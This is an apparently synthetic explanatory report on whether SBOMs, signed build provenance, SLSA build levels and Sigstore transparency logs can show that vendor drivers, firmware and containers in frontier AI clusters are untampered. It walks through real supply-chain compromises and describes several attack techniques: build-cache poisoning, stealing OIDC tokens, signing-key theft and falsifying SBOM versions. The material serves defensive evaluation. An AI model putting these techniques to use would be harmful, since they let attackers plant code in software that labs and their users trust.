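# SBOMs, build provenance and reproducible builds as evidence that vendor software in AI clusters is untampered

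## What would show that vendor software is untampered?

A software supply chain is everything that happens to a program between the people who write it and the machine that runs it. Attackers who cannot break into a well-guarded organization sometimes break into one of its suppliers and get in through the supplier's updates. Several kinds of evidence make such an attack harder to hide. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable inventory of the components in a piece of software. Build provenance is a record of the machines, process and inputs used to make a program. A reproducible build gives bit-for-bit identical output each time it is repeated with the same inputs, so outsiders can check a vendor's file by rebuilding it.

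Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, train and run those models on clusters of thousands of servers fitted with graphics processors (GPUs). Much of the software on those servers comes from vendors, and the lab often cannot read it. A third party, meaning a reviewer who is neither the vendor nor the lab, could examine SBOMs, build provenance and reproducible builds as evidence that the software is untampered. Whether the reviewer could verify this depends on what "untampered" means and who the adversary is.

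The lowest layer of vendor software is the firmware in the GPU, the network card, the server's mainboard and the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer that can control the server and update its firmware remotely. The operating system and GPU driver run above the firmware, and above them are the compute libraries that turn a model's arithmetic into GPU instructions. Much of this software reaches the lab in containers, which bundle a program with the files it needs. Management tools install, schedule and monitor all of it. NVIDIA, the leading GPU maker, divides its AI Enterprise product into infrastructure software (drivers, operators for the Kubernetes scheduling system, a cluster manager) and application software (frameworks, libraries, development kits). It updates the application containers every month, so a reviewer's findings are soon out of date.

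Tampering with these layers matters because they are close to the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. A GPU driver runs with the highest privileges in the operating system and manages the memory into which the lab loads the weights. Code hidden in the driver could read them even if the lab keeps them encrypted on disk. A large model's weights are hard to smuggle out because of their size, but hidden code could start by stealing something smaller, such as a decryption key or an administrator's password. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organization RAND, lists 38 ways to steal weights and gives supply-chain attacks their own category. The possible targets it lists include GPUs, chip-embedded code, operating systems, monitoring tools and third-party libraries.

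### Source code, hashes and signatures

Programmers write source code, which people can read. A compiler translates it into machine code, which a processor can execute but people can read only slowly and with much guesswork. A vendor of closed-source software ships the machine code and keeps the source code private. The customer receives an artifact, which is a fixed file or set of files such as a driver package, a container image or a firmware image.

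A hash is a short string of fixed length, computed from a file of any length, that identifies the file. The widely used hash function SHA-256 returns 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same SHA-256 hash. Two people can therefore check whether they hold the same ten-gigabyte container by comparing 64 characters, but a match doesn't show that the container is safe.

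A digital signature ties a hash to the holder of a key. The vendor keeps a private key *sk* and publishes the matching public key *pk*. To sign a file *f*, it computes *s* = Sign(*sk*, H(*f*)) and ships *s* with the file. A customer who receives a file *f′* runs Verify(*pk*, H(*f′*), *s*), which succeeds only if *s* was made by signing the hash of *f′* with *sk*. A certification authority usually confirms the vendor's identity and issues a certificate that binds the public key to the vendor's name. Cooper, Regenscheid and colleagues (2018), at the US standards institute NIST and the National Security Agency, included firmware, operating systems and container images among the products that need this protection. These make up most of the software in a cluster.

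The update channel delivers new versions of the software to customers, for example through a download site, a package repository or a container registry. It attracts attackers because customers download files from it and install them with administrator rights, often automatically.

### From a commit to a running server

Suppose a GPU vendor is preparing a driver release. The points where an attacker could interfere largely match the threat list in version 1.2 of SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification for grading how trustworthy provenance and source histories are.

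A developer at the vendor submits a commit, a recorded change to the driver's source code, to the repository, and a colleague reviews and accepts it. An attacker could get a malicious change in by using a stolen account, bribing an employee, or writing code that looks harmless to the reviewer. An attacker could also break into the repository server, as did the intruders who inserted two malicious commits into the source of the PHP programming language. Whoever controls the server can also send altered source to the build machines and clean source to everyone else, a scenario SLSA gives as an example.

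The vendor's build platform, the machines and services that turn source code into an artifact, fetches the source, adds dependencies (mostly libraries that other people wrote) and runs the compiler. An attacker at this stage can tamper with the artifact without changing the source. In one of SLSA's examples, the attacker gives the compiler an extra instruction that replaces a login check with the constant "true", so the program lets everybody in. The SolarWinds intruders also attacked this stage, using an implant that added malicious behavior during each build. Dependencies can also contain malicious code when they arrive. In 2018 somebody put code that stole Bitcoin wallet keys into the dependencies of event-stream, a popular JavaScript package, and according to RAND, users downloaded it 8 million times in the nearly two months before anyone noticed.

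The finished package goes to the vendor's signing system and then to its download server. An attacker who can insert a file just before signing gets a genuine signature on it. An attacker with only the upload credentials can swap the file afterwards, as happened at Codecov, a maker of code-testing tools. Customers who check signatures should detect the swap, but some do not check.

At the lab, an automated job downloads the driver, verifies its signature, stores a copy in an internal registry and adds it to the servers' boot image. The servers load the driver when they reboot. An intruder in the lab's network could replace the file after the signature check or disable the check. An intruder who controlled a server's BMC could replace the firmware beneath the driver without changing the driver.

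### Three claims in one word

To call the running driver untampered is to make three separate claims about it.

Source integrity means that the source code is what the producer intended and that nobody has altered it since the producer accepted it. The PHP intruders violated source integrity. An outside reviewer cannot check the producer's intentions directly, so in practice the evidence is who proposed a change, who approved it, and whether anyone later rewrote the change history.

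Build integrity means that the artifact came from that source and its declared dependencies, with nothing added. SLSA's definition also requires that nobody modify artifacts as they pass between stages, and its list of build threats includes threats during publication and distribution. The SolarWinds attack broke build integrity but left the code in the repository clean, so even a full review of that code would have found nothing.

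Runtime integrity means that the software running on a machine is the same artifact that somebody checked. SLSA doesn't address this, because it covers how software is made and delivered. This is an important omission for a lab's cluster, because even perfect evidence about a driver package is of little use if the servers run something else.

Hashes can link the claims. Commits and artifacts have hashes, and hardware in some devices can record hashes of the code that the devices load. Evidence of build integrity links a source revision's hash to an artifact's hash, and evidence of runtime integrity links that artifact's hash to a measurement from a particular server. A reviewer needs both links, plus some reason to trust the source revision.

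### What a vendor's signature proves

Almost all serious vendors sign their releases, but a valid signature covers a rather short part of the path from source code to running software. Cooper, Feldman and Witte (2018), in *Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing*, described a signature as identifying "who was in control of the code at the time it was signed" and as showing that nobody has modified the code since. It does not cover anything before the signing, which includes all of source integrity and most of build integrity, or anything after the customer checks the signature.

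A valid signature identifies the key that signed a file, but someone other than the vendor may have used that key. In 2022 the Lapsus$ extortion group stole about a terabyte of data from NVIDIA and published part of it. The leak contained two certificates that NVIDIA's developers use to sign drivers and executables, according to TechRadar's *Stolen Nvidia code signing certificates used to sign off malware*. Within days researchers found malware that carried NVIDIA signatures. Both certificates had expired, but Windows could still load the files because it treats certificates issued before 29 July 2015 more leniently, according to ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection*. AI clusters mostly run Linux, so these certificates were probably no direct threat to them, but there too a signature check can work as designed and still accept files the vendor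 never signed.

More recently, in 2026, malicious code ran inside the process OpenAI used to sign its Mac applications. Attackers had hijacked the account of the maintainer of Axios, a popular JavaScript package, and published two poisoned versions. An automated workflow with access to OpenAI's signing certificate downloaded and ran one of them. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Google attributed the attack to a North Korean group. OpenAI described its replacement of the signing material as proactive. The attackers may have reached the workflow without targeting OpenAI, since SecurityWeek noted that many organizations may have been affected in the few hours before the packages were removed.

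An attacker doesn't need to steal a signing key if the vendor signs the malicious file itself. Cooper and colleagues list this threat alongside key theft. It happened at SolarWinds, which signed its own backdoored updates. They advise generating keys on protected hardware and possibly requiring two or more trusted people to approve each signature. This is sensible, but an outsider cannot tell from the signature whether the vendor followed the advice.

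A signature also does not show that every customer received the same file. Whoever holds the signing key can sign an ordinary driver for most customers and a modified one for a single lab, and both will pass the check. This would suit an attacker who wants to steal one lab's weights without being noticed.

### Altered, vulnerable or dishonest

Discussions of supply-chain security often conflate three questions: whether somebody altered the software, whether it has exploitable flaws, and whether the vendor is honest. Evidence that helps answer one can be worthless for answering another.

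Untampered software can still have dangerous flaws. The Log4Shell vulnerability was in Log4j, a widely used Java logging component, for close to a decade before its disclosure, and every untampered copy of the affected versions had it. SLSA does not cover code quality, and a reviewer who confirms that a driver is exactly what the vendor built has learned nothing about its bugs.

Genuine software can also come from a dishonest vendor. The CIA and German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and through it gained access to the classified information of dozens of countries over several decades. The machines would have passed any integrity test because they were what their producer intended. RAND adds that governments may compel a supplier by law or reach a secret agreement with it. For closed-source software, SLSA does not protect against a malicious producer.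 It suggests considering legal and reputational incentives, and describes trust in the producer as "a judgement call with no straightforward answer".

These categories can be hard to tell apart in practice. An insider can plant a flaw that looks like an honest mistake, and a reviewer who finds it may never learn whether it was deliberate. Still, the same line of code violates source integrity if an employee adds it against the vendor's wishes, but not if the employee is carrying out the vendor's secret policy.

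### The adversary and the third party

The attacker that matters most for frontier model weights is a well-resourced state service. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a scale of attackers from RAND's earlier work, on which RAND also bases its security levels. The scale's fourth category, OC4, is a year-long operation by about 100 people with varied skills, a budget of up to $10 million, and state resources such as legal cover and the interception of communications. The leading cyber powers can run more than 100 of these a year. The fifth, OC5, is an operation by about 1,000 people over several years with up to $1 billion, which even the most capable states reserve for a handful of priorities. OC4 is a reasonable minimum for a frontier lab to assume, and the best models could plausibly attract OC5.

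Supply-chain attacks do not require a state. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted judged software supply-chain compromise feasible even for an amateur with a few days and $1,000, though they were considering the theft of research ideas, which leak more easily than weights. A state can be more patient and combine methods. It can breach a vendor's build platform, place or recruit an employee there, steal a signing key, and send the altered release to only one customer. It can also stay hidden, and national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Testing SBOMs, build provenance and reproducible builds against famous compromises therefore covers only attacks that somebody caught.

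No evidence could help against an attacker without limits, so this section assumes that the state service cannot make a second file with the same SHA-256 hash or forge a signature without the key. It can corrupt any one organization, perhaps several, but not every independent organization that might examine the same artifact.

The third party might be an auditor, a government institute or an insurer. It can obtain the artifacts that the lab receives, with their hashes and signatures, and read public material, including open-source code, SBOMs, provenance and transparency logs (append-only records that make it possible to detect whether different people are shown different artifacts). The lab also gives it any signed measurements that the machines can produce and an inventory of installed software, which on its own is an unverified claim by the lab. The third party does not see the weights,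 and it cannot read a vendor's private source code or inspect the vendor's build platform unless the vendor agrees.

A reviewer of an open-source package can start from its public repository. For closed vendor software, which has no such starting point, SLSA relies on "the trustworthiness of claims made by the vendor", which customers can support with contract terms or certification by an outside auditor. Certification may well be worth having, but the next reviewer must then trust the auditor as well as the vendor, and has nothing more to check.

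## What does a software bill of materials prove?

A software bill of materials (SBOM) describes a program as a tree of components. For example, a driver package contains files and libraries, and those libraries contain other libraries. The SBOM should list each component with its maker, version and place in the tree. Components that the SBOM's author made are called first-party, and all others are called third-party. "Third-party" here does not refer to the outside reviewer.

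Most SBOMs use one of two file formats, SPDX from the Linux Foundation or CycloneDX from the software-security foundation OWASP.

### Three ways to make an SBOM

A tool can make an SBOM from the source code before the build, mostly by reading the files used by package managers, the programs that download a project's libraries. A project file lists the libraries the developers asked for, often with a range of acceptable versions. A lock file records the exact version of every library the package manager chose, including those that other libraries depend on. A tool that has only the project file must guess the missing libraries and exact versions or leave them out.

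A tool can also record components during the build, as the compiler uses them. This can catch a library that was installed on the build machine but isn't listed in any project file.

The remaining method is to analyze the finished artifact. Binary-analysis tools look for text strings, embedded metadata and features typical of a programming language, according to *UniBOM* (2025). A reviewer who has a closed driver without its source code has to work this way. According to *Software Dark Matter* (Reddypalle, Roellke and Torres-Arias, 2026), most SBOMs come from finished artifacts, but the tools that generate them rely on records left by package managers and largely ignore other files.

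SBOMs made from the source code, the build and the finished binary can disagree even if every tool works as designed. Suppose a driver's lock file names version 1.3 of a compression library, but the build machine has version 1.2 installed and the compiler copies that into the driver. The source SBOM lists 1.3 and the build SBOM lists 1.2. The binary SBOM may omit the library, because the compiler can strip out the text that would have identified it. A source SBOM may also include testing tools that never reach the customer.

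There is also no agreed definition of a component. *Poking Around in the Dark* (Reichmann, Krane and colleagues, 2026) compares the official definitions and finds that code a program loads while running counts as a component under the German security agency's definition but not under the European Union's. Two people could therefore honestly write different SBOMs for the same driver.

### The 2026 minimum elements

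CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) is the closest thing to a common standard for SBOM contents. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published it on 29 July with 17 partner bodies from the US and abroad. It replaces a 2021 list and raises the number of data fields from seven to 17. The older fields mostly identify the component (its name, version, producer and dependencies) and the SBOM itself (its author and date). Three of the new fields are relevant to tampering.

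The first is a hash of each component, with the name of the hash algorithm. CISA defines the component hash as the hash of the executable artifact, so a customer can check whether a delivered file is the one the SBOM describes. An SBOM author who doesn't have the artifact should mark the hash as unknown.

The second is the author's signature on the SBOM itself. This was a late addition. CISA's draft for comment, *2025 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2025), did not include it among the new fields.

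The generation context records whether the author made the SBOM before, during or after the build. A reviewer needs this to interpret the rest of the SBOM, since one made before the build cannot describe anything the build added.

An SBOM should cover all components at every depth, and its author must mark gaps. The 2021 text had a single category for missing information, but authors should now state whether they don't know something or are withholding it. This is an improvement for closed vendor software, because a reviewer can ask about a withheld entry, and customers may treat an SBOM as incomplete if it withholds essential data. However, the rule depends on the author's honesty, because an author can delete an entry without marking the gap, and the SBOM won't show that anything is missing.

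The document covers the signature but puts the accuracy, coverage and completeness of the data outside its scope. For checking the data, it suggests only that organizations might use open-source repositories or binary-analysis tools to look for unlisted components. A signed SBOM that meets all the minimum elements is therefore still a claim by its author, and a reviewer needs other evidence to know whether it is true.

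### An invented driver package

Suppose a fictional vendor, Orrin Graphics, releases version 7.2.0 of its GPU driver. The package contains two first-party files and one third-party file, monitoring code that Orrin downloaded ready-made from PyPI, the public repository for Python packages. Orrin makes the SBOM at the end of its build and signs it. The table shows the SBOM's main fields, with shortened hashes, for an honest build and for one in which an intruder altered the kernel module, the part of the driver that runs inside the operating system.

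| File | Producer | Version | Hash in honest SBOM | Hash in SBOM after tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| orrin.ko (kernel module) | Orrin Graphics | 7.2.0 | 5d0e…91c4 | e83b…07fa |
| liborrin.so (management library) | Orrin Graphics | 7.2.0 | 1a77…c20d | 1a77…c20d |
| metricpack.whl (monitoring code) | Metricpack project | 3.1.4 | 9c42…6be8 | 9c42…6be8 |

The intruder adds the malicious code on Orrin's build platform as the compiler produces the module. The build then continues as usual. The SBOM tool hashes the finished files, and Orrin's signing system signs the SBOM and the package.

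A customer who checks the result finds nothing wrong. The signature is valid, every file matches its listed hash, and a search for known vulnerabilities finds none. The list isn't missing any components, because the malicious code is not a separate component with its own name and version. It is part of orrin.ko, which the SBOM lists correctly.

Let *f* be the honest module and *f′* the altered one. The SBOM contains the hash H(*f′*) and the customer receives *f′*, so the comparison succeeds whatever the intruder put into *f′*. To notice the change, the customer would need H(*f*), the hash of an honest build. Orrin never published that hash, and if it ran all its builds on the compromised platform, Orrin doesn't have it either. Comparing with the hashes from version 7.1 wouldn't reveal the tampering, because an ordinary update changes them too.

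The component hashes do reveal when an attacker has swapped a file after Orrin made the SBOM. The package signature should already reveal this, but the hashes also show which file changed.

Comparing SBOMs could also help detect an attack on a single lab. If the intruder gives that lab the altered driver and a matching SBOM, and gives everyone else the honest pair, the lab's SBOM will list a different hash from other customers' SBOMs for the same version. *Trustworthy and Confidential SBOM Exchange* (2025) considers a similar attack, in which a producer sends a misleading SBOM to one customer and a faithful one to another, and proposes a system that lets customers observe each other's copies. Comparison won't reveal the attack if every customer gets the altered driver and its matching SBOM.

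### When a third-party file has changed

Now suppose the intruder leaves Orrin's own files alone and adds the malicious code to metricpack.whl. The SBOM tool again records the altered file's hash, say 2b90…d35a, and the signature is again valid. But Metricpack comes from a project outside Orrin, and PyPI lists the hash of version 3.1.4 as 9c42…6be8. A reviewer who compares the two hashes will know that the file in the driver package is not the one the project released.

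Özkan, Zou and Singelée (2024), in *Supply Chain Insecurity*, built a working version of this check for Python. Their tool compares the hash of each package in an SBOM with the official hash from PyPI. They point out that a hash in an SBOM is not enough by itself, since an attacker can alter a library and then hash the altered version. They had to write their own SBOM generator because the standard one for Python recorded no hashes. They also had to keep the original package files, because installation unpacks them into a different form.

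The check also has limits. If Orrin had compiled Metricpack from source, its file would probably differ from the published one even without tampering. The reviewer should also hash the delivered file directly, because an SBOM generator could copy the publisher's hash from a lock file instead of computing it from the file Orrin ships. The check also assumes that the published release is untampered. The poisoned Axios releases came from the maintainer's real account, so they would have matched the repository's hashes.

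The more basic problem with a closed GPU driver is that the files a reviewer most wants to check are the vendor's own, and no one else publishes them.

### How accurate SBOMs are

The Orrin example assumed that the SBOM tool works perfectly. CISA has some confidence in the tools, but recent measurements are less encouraging. CISA dropped the 2021 wording about accommodating mistakes because, in its view, recipients can now expect accurate data.

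*Beyond Compliance* (Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues, 2026) compared four SBOM generators on 10,000 popular GitHub repositories. It also used each language's own package tools to establish the true list of components for 600 of these repositories, 200 in each of three languages. The table shows the average share of true components that each generator found.

| Generator | Python | Java | JavaScript |
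|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 57.3% | 38.2% | 86.7% |
| Microsoft | 66.4% | 98.4% | 80.3% |
| Trivy | 32.3% | 54.9% | 26.5% |
| Syft | 34.1% | 36.9% | 40.0% |

The tools also listed components that were not there. In Python, even the best tool, Microsoft's, had a precision of 44.4%, so on average more than half of its entries were wrong. Results for C and C++ matter more for drivers, but for those languages Bhuiyan and colleagues could only compare the tools with each other. In C++ projects, 53.7% of the components that GitHub's or Microsoft's tool reported appeared in both lists, or 41.7% when the versions also had to match. C projects gave similar results. Agreement is weak evidence of accuracy because two tools can make the same mistake, but where they differ, at least one must be wrong.

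SBOM generators can disagree even when each does fairly well on its own. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) reports strong results for cdxgen and gh-sbom when checked against known Python contents, but their package lists were only 32.83% consistent with each other.

Many of the gaps in SBOMs are design choices. *Mind the Gap* (Prado, Boinot and colleagues, 2026) tested three SBOM generators on 2,050 JavaScript and 1,276 Rust projects, using freshly made lock files as the reference. Syft found 43.78% of the JavaScript packages and 100% of the Rust packages. Trivy found 32.71% and 83.85%, and Cdxgen found about 99% in both languages. The low JavaScript figures are largely because Syft and Trivy leave out development dependencies by design. Programmers use these packages to build and test software but don't ship them. In one project, Syft listed all 2,249 shipped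 packages and none of the 4,930 development packages.

That choice is reasonable for identifying which vulnerable code the customer runs, but poor for detecting tampering, because development packages run on the vendor's machines and can alter the product there.

Prado and colleagues also checked which fields the tools filled in. Cdxgen gave hashes for about 98% of components, while Syft and Trivy gave none. Only cdxgen recorded a generation context. The tested versions predate the final 2026 elements, so this may improve, but many current SBOMs probably lack the hashes that any comparison depends on.

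In a more controlled study, Reichmann and colleagues wrote small programs in Python, Java, Go, PHP, Rust and C, brought known components into them in different ways, and ran five SBOM generators on each of 45 tests. The generators found most components that came through a package manager. None detected a source file copied into the project. When the build copied a compiled library into the finished program, two generators detected it in Java, but none did in Rust or C. None reported calls from other languages into the standard C library.

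These results probably matter more for a GPU driver than the averages do, because drivers are largely C and C++ code that doesn't come through a package manager. CISA advises SBOM authors to list copied code as if it were a separate local version of the original project, but these results suggest that a person would have to remember to do so.

Containers have a similar problem with files that no package record explains. Reddypalle and colleagues examined the Debian- and Ubuntu-based images among the 5,000 most downloaded on DockerHub, a public container registry. Every image had such files, and on average they made up 30% of an image (the median was 21%). Most are harmless, and a filter for files that could affect how the program runs or that look like secrets left about 1% to examine. The finds included private keys in a widely used image for build machines. The keys were the same in every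 copy, so an attacker could use them to impersonate a build machine and inject code. An SBOM made from package records would not have listed them.

All of these errors can occur without an attacker, but an attacker can also cause them deliberately. Özkan and colleagues found that someone with permission to edit a project could falsify its SBOM in six of the eight programming languages they examined. In their C++ example, editing one line of a project file made the SBOM list version 1.13 of a library instead of the vulnerable version 1.9. The four SBOM-reading programs they tested accepted the false version number because they did not check component hashes or require a signature. *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025), a review of the research literature, adds that attackers may be able to exploit differences in how tools read the same file.

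### Finding vulnerable components

The main purpose of SBOMs is to find components with known vulnerabilities, not to detect tampering. When researchers disclose a flaw in a common library, an organization with SBOMs can search them for the library's name and version instead of asking every vendor. This is useful for flaws like Log4Shell, because many organizations ran Log4j without knowing that it was buried several layers down in other products.

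A companion format, VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange), lets a producer state whether a known vulnerability affects its product. For example, Orrin might include a library with a published flaw but never call the faulty function. It could then issue a VEX statement that version 7.2.0 is not affected, so customers wouldn't need to investigate the flaw themselves.

There is good evidence that SBOMs can be accurate. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou, 2025) studied 2,414 open-source repositories in four languages and found that Syft and Trivy gave accurate and consistent results when they worked from lock files. It attributes much of the earlier disagreement to researchers giving the tools project files instead. This is only part of the explanation, because Prado and colleagues also used lock files and still found large gaps in JavaScript.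 However, the packages missing there were mainly ones that customers never run.

Zhou and colleagues checked a set of vulnerability scanner alerts by hand and found that 92.0% were false, mostly because the program never reached the vulnerable code. Analyzing which functions call which removed 61.9% of the false alerts. VEX does not solve this problem by itself, because it conveys the producer's conclusion without testing it. Still, false alerts waste time but don't hide flaws, and a lab that has to respond to the next Log4Shell is clearly better off with SBOMs. The case for SBOMs is weaker for drivers and firmware, where the tools miss more of the contents.

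The same search can help with one kind of tampering. Once somebody discovers that a published package is malicious, a lab can search its vendors' SBOMs for that version and remove the affected products within hours. This depends on someone else discovering the malicious package and on the vendor listing the right components. For instance, Axios ran in OpenAI's signing workflow, so an SBOM of the components inside the signed applications might not have listed it. Prado and colleagues argue for two SBOMs, one for what the vendor ships and one for what it uses during development, and a reviewer looking for tampering should ask for both.

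## What does signed build provenance prove?

An SBOM lists what a driver package contains, while build provenance records how the vendor built it. SLSA recommends a standard format for the provenance record and a procedure for checking it.

### The record, field by field

Suppose Orrin Graphics, the fictional vendor, also issues provenance for version 7.2.0 of its driver. The table shows the main fields, with shortened hashes.

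| Field | Content of Orrin's record | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | orrin-driver-7.2.0, hash b6f1…2a9d | The artifact |
| Builder identity | Orrin release platform | The build platform |
| Build type | Orrin driver release, template 2 | The process, and how to read the parameters |
| External parameters | Repository orrin/driver, tag release-7.2.0 | What the person or program that started the build asked for |
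| Resolved dependencies | Source commit 4c9e…e1b7, a compiler, metricpack 3.1.4, each with its hash | Files the build fetched |

A customer can link the provenance to their copy of the driver package by hashing the package and comparing the result with the hash in the provenance's subject field. The builder identity represents everything a reader has to trust to run the build correctly and record it accurately, including the build platform's hardware, software and staff.

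Anyone who can start a build can set its external parameters, so under SLSA these parameters are untrusted and verifiers should check them. The compiler instruction that disables a login check could enter a build as an external parameter. The platform may also record internal parameters, which it sets itself. Verifiers don't need to check these because they already trust the platform.

The resolved dependencies would interest a reviewer most, but they are the least reliable part of the record. Even at its highest level, SLSA requires only a best effort to list them. A library missing from Orrin's list could still be in the driver.

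### Checking the record

Provenance is useless until someone checks it. The verifier must first prepare a list of the build platforms it trusts, with their public keys, and a set of expectations for each package (the values its provenance should contain).

Let *f* be the downloaded file, *p* the provenance record and *s* the signature on it. The verifier accepts *f* if three checks succeed:

1. Verify(*pk*, H(*p*), *s*) succeeds, where *pk* is the key on the verifier's list for the platform named in *p*.
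2. H(*f*) equals the hash in the subject of *p*.
3. The builder identity, source repository, build type and external parameters in *p* match the expected values.

The first check catches records that a trusted platform did not sign, and the second catches files swapped after the build. People tend to neglect the third, but without it the other two prove little. Many build platforms accept work from anyone, so an attacker can copy an open-source project, add malicious code and build the copy on the same platform the real project uses. The signature will be valid and the hash will match, but the record will list the attacker's repository instead of the project's.

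SLSA describes the attacker's goal more formally. Suppose a build with parameters *P* produces an artifact with hash *X*, and a build with parameters *P′* produces one with hash *Y*. The attacker wants a signed record stating that *P* produced *Y*. To get one, the attacker can either tamper with the genuine build so that it produces *Y* or falsify the record of a different build.

A verifier can take its expectations from what the producer publishes or from the package's name, as in the Go programming language, where the name is the address of the source repository. It can also accept the first release it sees and investigate if the provenance of a later one differs. A reviewer of Orrin's closed driver would have to rely on Orrin's own statement or the driver's earlier releases. Comparing the provenance with either would reveal a build from an unexpected repository, but the reviewer still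 couldn't inspect the code in the expected one.

### Signed attestations and Sigstore

An ordinary code signature has one fixed meaning, such as "Orrin released this file", which the signer and the customer must agree on beforehand. In a signed attestation, the signer writes out the claim being made. Provenance is usually an in-toto attestation, named after an open-source framework for securing the steps of a software supply chain.

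An in-toto attestation has three layers. The predicate contains the claims, which for provenance are all the fields in Orrin's table except the subject. The statement attaches the predicate to an artifact's hash. The envelope adds the signature. The same layers can hold an SBOM, a test result or a record of a code review, so one program can process all of them.

Many open-source projects sign their attestations through Sigstore, a free public service. To limit the damage from a stolen signing key, it uses keys that last only minutes:

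1. The build platform gives the running build a token that identifies its repository, workflow file and branch. The token follows a standard called OpenID Connect (OIDC).
2. The build creates a new key pair and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certification authority.
3. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that binds the key to that identity for about ten minutes.
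4. The build signs the attestation, records the signature in a public transparency log called Rekor, and discards the private key.

The certificate has expired by the time a customer checks the signature, but the log entry shows that the signing took place while the certificate was valid.

A transparency log hashes its entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one root hash remains. To prove that an entry is in a log of *n* entries, the operator supplies about log₂ *n* hashes, or about 30 for a billion entries. Anyone can recompute the root from the entry and these hashes. Changing or deleting an old entry would change the root. An operator could still show different logs to different people, so observers need to compare the roots they receive.

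A public transparency log could help against an attack on a single lab. If the lab refuses any driver whose attestation is not in the log, an attacker who makes a special version of the driver for that lab has to leave a public entry for it. Orrin's staff or an outside reviewer could then notice that version 7.2.0 has two different hashes. However, someone has to monitor the log for this to work. SLSA also recommends transparency logs without requiring them, so a vendor that signs privately with its own key can meet every build level.

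### What each build level is meant to stop

SLSA grades builds from Level 0 to Level 3 by how hard it is to falsify the provenance.

| Build level | Main requirement | What it is meant to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing |
| 1 | Provenance exists, though it may be incomplete and unsigned | Honest mistakes, such as building from the wrong commit |
| 2 | A hosted platform generates and signs the provenance | Tampering after the build, and attackers who are unskilled or fear legal or financial penalties |
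| 3 | The platform also isolates builds and keeps the signing key away from the build steps | Tampering during the build by insiders, other users of the platform or holders of stolen credentials |

Forging provenance is trivial at SLSA Level 1 and takes a deliberate attack at Level 2, though SLSA says that attack "may be easy to perform". Build steps run code that the developers choose, and a Level 2 platform doesn't have to isolate that code from other builds or from the secrets used to sign the provenance.

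Level 3 adds that separation. One build must not be able to alter another running at the same time, leave anything behind for the next one, or put false entries into a shared cache, which stores files from earlier builds to save time. The platform must itself generate or verify almost every field of the provenance, out of reach of the build steps.

According to the specification, forging Level 3 provenance requires exploiting a vulnerability "beyond the capabilities of most adversaries". That is a reasonable standard for ordinary software, but the state services that might want frontier model weights are more capable than most adversaries. An OC4 operation could spend months looking for such a vulnerability. Level 3 also doesn't protect against someone who controls the build platform, such as a malicious administrator. An administrator, or an intruder with an administrator's password, can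 run code on the platform and reach its signing keys.

The first draft of SLSA had a fourth level with stricter requirements, including a complete list of dependencies and a build that others could reproduce. Version 1.0 dropped that level, and SLSA now mentions a fourth build level only as a possible future addition.

The provenance record does not prove which SLSA level a build platform meets. Each verifier decides how far to trust each platform, and may treat one that claims Level 3 as Level 2.

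### Source code and dependencies

The build levels assume the source code is sound. In November 2025 SLSA released version 1.2, which added a separate Source track with four levels. Source Level 1 requires a version control system. Level 2 requires a history that nobody can rewrite and a signed record of who made each change, created at the time of the change. At Level 3 the repository platform must continuously enforce the project's own rules, such as mandatory tests. At Level 4 two trusted people must agree to every change.

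Level 4 is the most relevant to an insider or a stolen account because one person cannot add code alone. It doesn't stop two colluding employees, a reviewer who approves changes without reading them, or malicious code that looks like an honest mistake. SLSA lists all three as threats it does not address. The guarantees also don't cover code added before a project adopted the track, and much of a GPU driver could predate adoption by years.

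A build level doesn't carry over to dependencies either. Orrin's driver could reach Build Level 3 while the Metricpack file inside it has no provenance. SLSA chose this rule because requiring all dependencies to reach Level 3 first would be unworkable. Orrin would have to wait for every library, the compiler, the compiler that built the compiler, and so on.

A reviewer can check dependencies one by one using the resolved dependencies in each record, but the list may be incomplete, and the chain of dependencies always reaches something without provenance. A Level 3 rating for a container with hundreds of packages is therefore weak evidence about most of its contents. SLSA's *Tracks*, a working draft, proposes a Dependency track that would grade how an organization brings in third-party software. It also proposes a Build Environment track for detecting tampering with the machines that run builds.

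### Attacks through genuine release pipelines

Since 2024, several projects' own automated release processes have been made to publish attackers' code. These attacks are a good test of provenance because the right platform signed the records. All involved public Python or JavaScript packages, and most used GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service.

Ultralytics makes a widely used Python library for computer vision. In December 2024 attackers published four versions of it that contained cryptocurrency-mining code. They made the first two by poisoning a cache that the release build used, and Socket, a security company, noted that both had signed provenance. They uploaded the other two with an old token that the project had never revoked, and these had no provenance.

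A careful verifier could easily have rejected the second pair, because they lacked the attestations that earlier releases had and matched no activity in the source repository. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) predicted that such gaps would become easier to detect once installation tools began to check attestations, which implies that the tools were not yet doing so.

The first pair would have passed. A reviewer who compared the published files with the recorded source commit would probably have found the extra code, since the attackers added it during the build. That comparison is practical for Python, which people can read, but much harder for a compiled driver.

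The attack on Ultralytics did not bypass PyPI's provenance signing, although the company's chief executive said it had. Socket reported that William Woodruff of Trail of Bits, which helped build PyPI's attestations, pointed out that the workflow had produced valid attestations, and that their timestamps and source references helped to confirm the poisoned cache. The provenance accurately described a compromised build, which helped investigators but not the people who had already installed the package.

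A more elaborate version of the attack hit TanStack, a maker of popular JavaScript libraries, on 11 May 2026. An outsider proposed a change, and an unsafe workflow ran the submitted code with the project's privileges. The code poisoned a cache that the genuine release workflow later loaded. The attacker's code then searched the memory of the build process, found the OIDC token and used it to publish directly to npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. InfoQ (2026) reported that the attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes. The malware then spread to other projects, including packages from the AI developer Mistral.

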